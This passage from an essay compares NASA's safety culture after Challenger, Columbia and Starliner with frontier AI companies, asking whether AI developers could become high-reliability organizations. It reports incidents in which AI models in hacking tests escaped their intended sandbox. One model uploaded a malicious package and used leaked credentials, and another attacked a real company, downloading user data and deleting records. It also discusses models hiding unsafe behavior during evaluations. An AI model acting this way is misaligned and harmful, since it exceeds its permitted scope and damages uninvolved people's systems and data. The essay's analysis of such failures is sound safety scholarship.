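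Her main example is the merger of the Boston and Manchester, New Hampshire, radar facilities, which began in 2004. The new control room was so large that controllers struggled to hear one another, and the first two Manchester controllers to train on Boston's airspace failed. After arguing over solutions, managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room, let the two groups share some sectors of airspace and keep others, and matched pay to the difficulty of the airspace each controller had mastered. The controllers had a legal right to take part in such decisions, but on the Challenger teleconference, people with useful information kept quiet because they were subordinates.

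The comparison makes it hard to blame NASA's losses on a shortage of money alone. But it cannot separate the effect of open argument from that of technology, because controllers work with standardized aircraft and the shuttle was experimental. That difference is central to the claim that NASA could not have been an HRO. The cases also differ in severity, since the Boston merger was a difficult reorganization, not a disaster.

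Casler instead identifies missing practices in a comparison across ten dimensions. But the comparison appeared after both accidents, and knowing that an organization has lost two crews makes it easy to find fault with its communication or training.

NASA's records could help decide between these accounts if researchers also examined hazards that never hurt anyone. For each hazard that engineers disputed, they could note whether the objectors had data. If Boin and van Eeten are right, objections backed by data usually stopped a launch, and equally serious objections without data did not. If objections backed by data also failed whenever the schedule was tight, production pressure would be the better explanation.

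Vaughan's account implies that limits on acceptable damage rose gradually for many parts of the shuttle, with NASA citing each decision as precedent for the next, even in years when oversight was strong. If the Board is right, the limits should have loosened as independent checks disappeared and tightened when NASA restored them. Boin and Schulman's claim about conditions suggests that even a well-run organization will suffer losses when it flies new and poorly understood spacecraft. This is harder to test because there have been too few crewed programs to separate good management from luck.

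### NASA since Columbia

In 2004 the consulting firm Behavioral Science Technology surveyed NASA's staff and reported that they were committed to safety in principle but did not feel fully comfortable raising concerns with management. The shuttle then made 22 more flights without a loss before it retired in 2011. Even at the earlier rate of one loss in about 57 flights, the chance of such a run was roughly two in three.

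Boeing's Starliner capsule is a more informative case. It carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could not dock until four of them recovered. The Space Review's *We failed them* summarizes the 312-page investigation report that NASA released in February 2026. The report's account of the organization draws on 66 interviews.

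Much of what happened with Boeing's Starliner capsule resembles the history of the shuttle's O-rings. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, which carried no crew. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that investigators of those flights often stopped short of the cause, applied a fix or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly". Tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might overheat beyond their qualification limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the question. Some of those involved felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe.

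NASA acknowledged that its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. It classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, but that category also covers any accident costing more than $2 million, so the classification alone is weak evidence of danger to the crew. The capsule's return is stronger evidence, because another thruster failed on the way down, and the failure of its one remaining backup would have killed anyone aboard.

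Starliner returned without its crew because NASA had decided, amid bitter disagreement, to bring the astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule. Engineers were still looking for the technical root cause of the spacecraft's problems in early 2026. NASA therefore acted on unresolved doubts, which Boin and van Eeten's account of the shuttle program would not lead readers to expect. But the Starliner crew could wait on the space station for months, an option Columbia's crew did not have.

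The Artemis program, which is to return astronauts to the Moon, is a more encouraging example. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the heat shield suffered more damage than expected. NASA kept the same design for the crewed Artemis II despite some objections, according to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*. After that flight returned in April 2026, NASA (2026) reported that the shield had lost much less charred material than on Artemis I, in line with ground tests. In October, NASA announced that further analysis had confirmed this. The result is evidence that the engineers understood the problem, though tests and a clean flight had also reassured those who studied the O-rings in 1981.

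The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was confident about Artemis II before it flew but judged the plan for Artemis III, then a Moon landing, to be high risk. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III* describes the panel's concern about a "stacking of firsts", including new spacesuits, a new lander and refueling in space. In the same annual report, the panel asked NASA to declare mishaps and serious close calls promptly, according to NASA's summary. NASA has since changed Artemis III to a docking test in Earth orbit, without waiting for an accident.

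Many of the firsts have now moved to Artemis IV, which NASA plans to land on the Moon in 2028. In October 2026, the panel said it would recommend re-examining that mission too (Smith 2026, *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*). Isaacman wants a landing before January 2029. NASA requires one uncrewed landing test, followed by an engine restart, but it doesn't require the lander to take off and return to lunar orbit until astronauts are aboard.

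## Whether frontier AI companies could become high-reliability organizations

Boin and Schulman do not discuss AI in their article. Applying their argument to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models of their time, is an inference. The inference holds only to the extent that these companies lack the conditions NASA lacked.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies with the organizations behind the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that AI companies show the same pressure to release, the same false comfort from past success, and similar weaknesses in internal communication and outside oversight. They build on Vaughan's work and do not cite Boin and Schulman. They ask how a company drifts toward failure, not whether it could ever have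 been an HRO. They concede that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

### Proposals to apply the model to AI

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, proposed high-reliability organizations as a model for organizations that use AI in high-risk work, such as police forces and navies. He concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. In 15 deployments at public events, face recognition helped the South Wales police catch 234 people with outstanding warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thought a police force could cope with this by having people check every alarm, but that an officer with a body camera could not do the same while confronting someone who might be armed.

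Dietterich's rule is stricter than Boin and Schulman's approach because it would keep the technology away from any organization that cannot be a high-reliability organization. He was writing about users of AI, but if the rule applied to developers, it might forbid them to build some models.

People who want AI developers to become HROs can point to hospitals, some of which have deliberately copied the model. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. It counted an event as serious if a departure from the standard of care reached a patient and did more than minor temporary harm. The figure calls for some caution because it relied on staff reports, and doctors, who had no formal training in reporting, mostly left it to nurses. Even if the figure is accurate, the improvement took most of a decade in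 a field where mistakes often become obvious quickly because they injure a patient.

AI companies have less to build a safety culture on than nuclear plants do. People at a nuclear plant work close to the hazard, and drills remind them of it. The worst harms from AI would be rare, would fall mostly on outsiders, and may lie in the future. Developers also disagree about how likely these harms are. Much of the industry's culture comes from academic research, where few people expect their work to be dangerous, and from startups that value speed.

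Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install. They accept that the practices of high-reliability organizations can help, but argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. The engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing were allowed to raise their concern, but NASA had made no such agreement.

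Outside auditors could check some of this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors periodically review a company's governance and safety culture, using internal records and staff interviews. They describe four levels of assurance but consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, so for now an AI company's claim to be an HRO would rest partly on trust.

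At least one company leader holds a view close to that of the HRO school. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and that the right choices can make those risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", alignment being the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He complains that Amodei asserts the theory more than he argues for it. NASA's history is a reason to want a fuller argument, since good practices may not be enough when the conditions for high reliability are missing.

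### Understood technology

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model was instructed to retrieve hidden information from a target machine and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk, and deleted records.

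Anthropic had no warning of misbehavior this severe from its pre-release checks. Mythos 5 had kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not, and the company could not find a single root cause for this. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. In this respect, it was much like NASA, which kept encountering anomalies that nobody had studied.

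But Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, change the evidence the model saw and watch what it did next. NASA could not investigate this way, because it could not repeat Columbia's last mission with better photographs. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

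Being able to test models easily helps, but it does not make the technology well understood. Anthropic was wary of the 30 percent figure because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. He adds that an advanced model may hide unsafe behavior during an evaluation, a problem NASA engineers did not face when they inspected O-rings.

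Companies also replace their models quickly. Anthropic studied the fourth incident in less depth partly because it involved an early version of an older model with a significantly different mix of training. NASA flew the same basic vehicle for 30 years and could at least compare the damage from one flight to the next.

### Events that must never happen

NASA could easily name its worst outcome, but AI researchers have not agreed on theirs. Navaie is most concerned with catastrophes such as a loss of human control over advanced AI. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself and focus on failures in particular settings, such as a healthcare model that underestimated the needs of Black patients. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behavior, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction. These are sensible categories for an audit, but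 most are too broad to serve as precluded events, which must be clear enough for staff to work backward from, as a reactor crew can from a release of radioactivity.

Amodei's promise of very small risks is also probabilistic, since he grants that no one can reduce them to zero. The astronaut John Young took a similar position on the shuttle, but astronauts know what they are agreeing to. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders bear the risks of frontier AI with little ability to examine or contest them. The owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package had not agreed to take part in a test. This is a reason to hold AI companies to a stricter standard than NASA.

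### Trial and error

AI companies improve their models by testing them, finding faults and retraining them. This is safe only while the errors stay inside the test. Anthropic's hacking exercises were simulations in which a model could misbehave without hurting anyone, until the configuration error connected them to the internet and caused an accident.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the four incidents, but a separate case shows that isolation is not always available. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there. Testers sometimes need realistic conditions, in which a model's mistakes can have effects outside the test.

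Anthropic's response to the incidents showed some habits of a high-reliability organization. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three in July and encouraged other AI companies to review their own tests. Anthropic then found a fourth among records its first search had missed, widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity, and found no others as severe.

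The company also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion and regretted relying so heavily on what they said. At NASA, by contrast, a reassuring explanation of the O-ring damage lasted for years. Still, the fourth incident dated from January and went unnoticed for at least six months, during which the company could not learn from it.

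### Safety above schedule

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better secure its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. No incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects that included alignment.

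Shuttle managers wanted data before they would interrupt a flight, whereas Anthropic delayed a project without evidence that anything had gone wrong. The delay counts in Anthropic's favor, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company gave up by waiting. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining other models and had different work for its computers in those weeks.

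The delay may also have little effect on the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. This estimate is probably slightly too low.

Lifland expects more from a second measure, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The group estimates that keeping to this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures suggest that Anthropic gave up very little speed. The six weeks may still have been worthwhile, since better protection for the weights has value even if dangerous capabilities arrive with almost no delay.

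Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. NASA had deadlines and a tight budget, but it was not at risk of losing customers to a competitor, whereas an AI company that stops work can lose its place to a rival. Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it went public in November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering, and argued that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

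Amodei partly agrees. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and his November essay proposes legislation. Ortutay reports that he wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. HROs can stop work partly because their regulators support them. A law that bound every company in its jurisdiction would do more to provide that support than a change in any one company's culture, because rivals there could no longer gain by continuing work when another company stopped, though it would not bind companies abroad.

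### A long record

Barkett and colleagues note that none of the frontier AI companies is much more than a decade old. But these companies have far more cases to count than NASA had, since Anthropic alone could search 481 million transcripts.

However, the size of the number is misleading. The four incidents comprised seven test runs, or about one in 69 million if each run counts as one transcript, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts had shown enough sign of internet access to warrant a closer look. Anthropic limited its first search to about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six runs involving incidents, or one in 23,500. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, and neither is a good predictor of the rate for the next model.

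Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie cites this target but doubts that any such number makes sense for alignment, which lacks failure statistics, well-defined ways of failing and stable conditions. An AI model, unlike the shuttle, may run often enough to demonstrate its reliability, but that record becomes much less useful when the company replaces the model.

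### Narrower units

A defender of high-reliability theory could reply that these comparisons set too strict a standard. The Berkeley researchers studied flight decks and control rooms, and an AI company's research could remain experimental if the units that protect the public were highly reliable.

The team that guards model weights is a good candidate. It has a specific event to prevent, the theft of the weights, and can work backward to possible causes such as stolen passwords, careless contractors or badly configured machines. It can keep many of its methods when the model changes. The team that runs deployed services is another good candidate. It repeats similar work every day and can block a request or withdraw a model, which gives it something like the reactor crew's safe state.

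Anthropic's evidence gives this idea some support. The hacking tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic later found that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Separate filters in Claude Code, its programming product, would have blocked two of the three.

But the incidents happened in test environments built by an outside partner, not in the deployed service, so even a flawless service team would not have prevented them. The team guarding the weights has a different problem, because thieves change their methods and a company cannot recall a model once someone has copied it. Anthropic evidently thought its own protection needed work, because it delayed a model partly to improve that protection.

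Even so, a narrow unit is much more likely to meet the conditions than a whole company. It would need protection from the research side, such as a rule that no training run may start until the security team agrees. The Board wanted NASA's independent technical authority to have a similar power over launches. Without such a power, a careful unit could become responsible for a model it was not ready to protect.

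### Judging a company as reliability-seeking

An assessor who accepted Boin and Schulman's argument would ask what an AI company does when it doesn't understand its own technology, which is more useful than asking for a near-perfect record. The assessor could ask to see a list, written before the results came in, of findings that would stop a training run or a release, and ask who can overrule them. If no finding would stop the next release, the company's reviews may be no better a safeguard than NASA's shuttle reviews were.

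A company also needs a way to handle worries that nobody can yet prove. When a researcher has a serious doubt but no data, an assessor should find out who must pay for the test that would settle it, and whether the release waits for the result. Past cases would be more informative than written policy, especially those where the doubt turned out to be wrong and the delay cost money.

Companies regularly revise their safety policies, and an assessor has to judge whether the revisions reflect learning or drift. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the dates and direction of the changes with events outside the company. A learning company's revisions should follow new safety information and make its limits clearer or stronger, while a drifting company's should follow rivals' moves and become more permissive. Researchers could start now with the published versions, although the two may be hard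 to separate when a company responds to a rival and to a real safety finding in the same month.

The assessor should also ask who outside the company can investigate its incidents. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, do so for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. This is far more access than most outsiders get. Karpf objects to this kind of monitoring because bank regulators are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties, so it matters what happens when the evaluator objects and the company disagrees.

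These questions don't establish how much risk is too much. A company could answer all of them well and still be building something that no organization can yet handle safely. Dietterich's rule covers that case. An assessor who judges companies as reliability-seeking organizations would need some version of it and the authority to tell a careful company not to go ahead.
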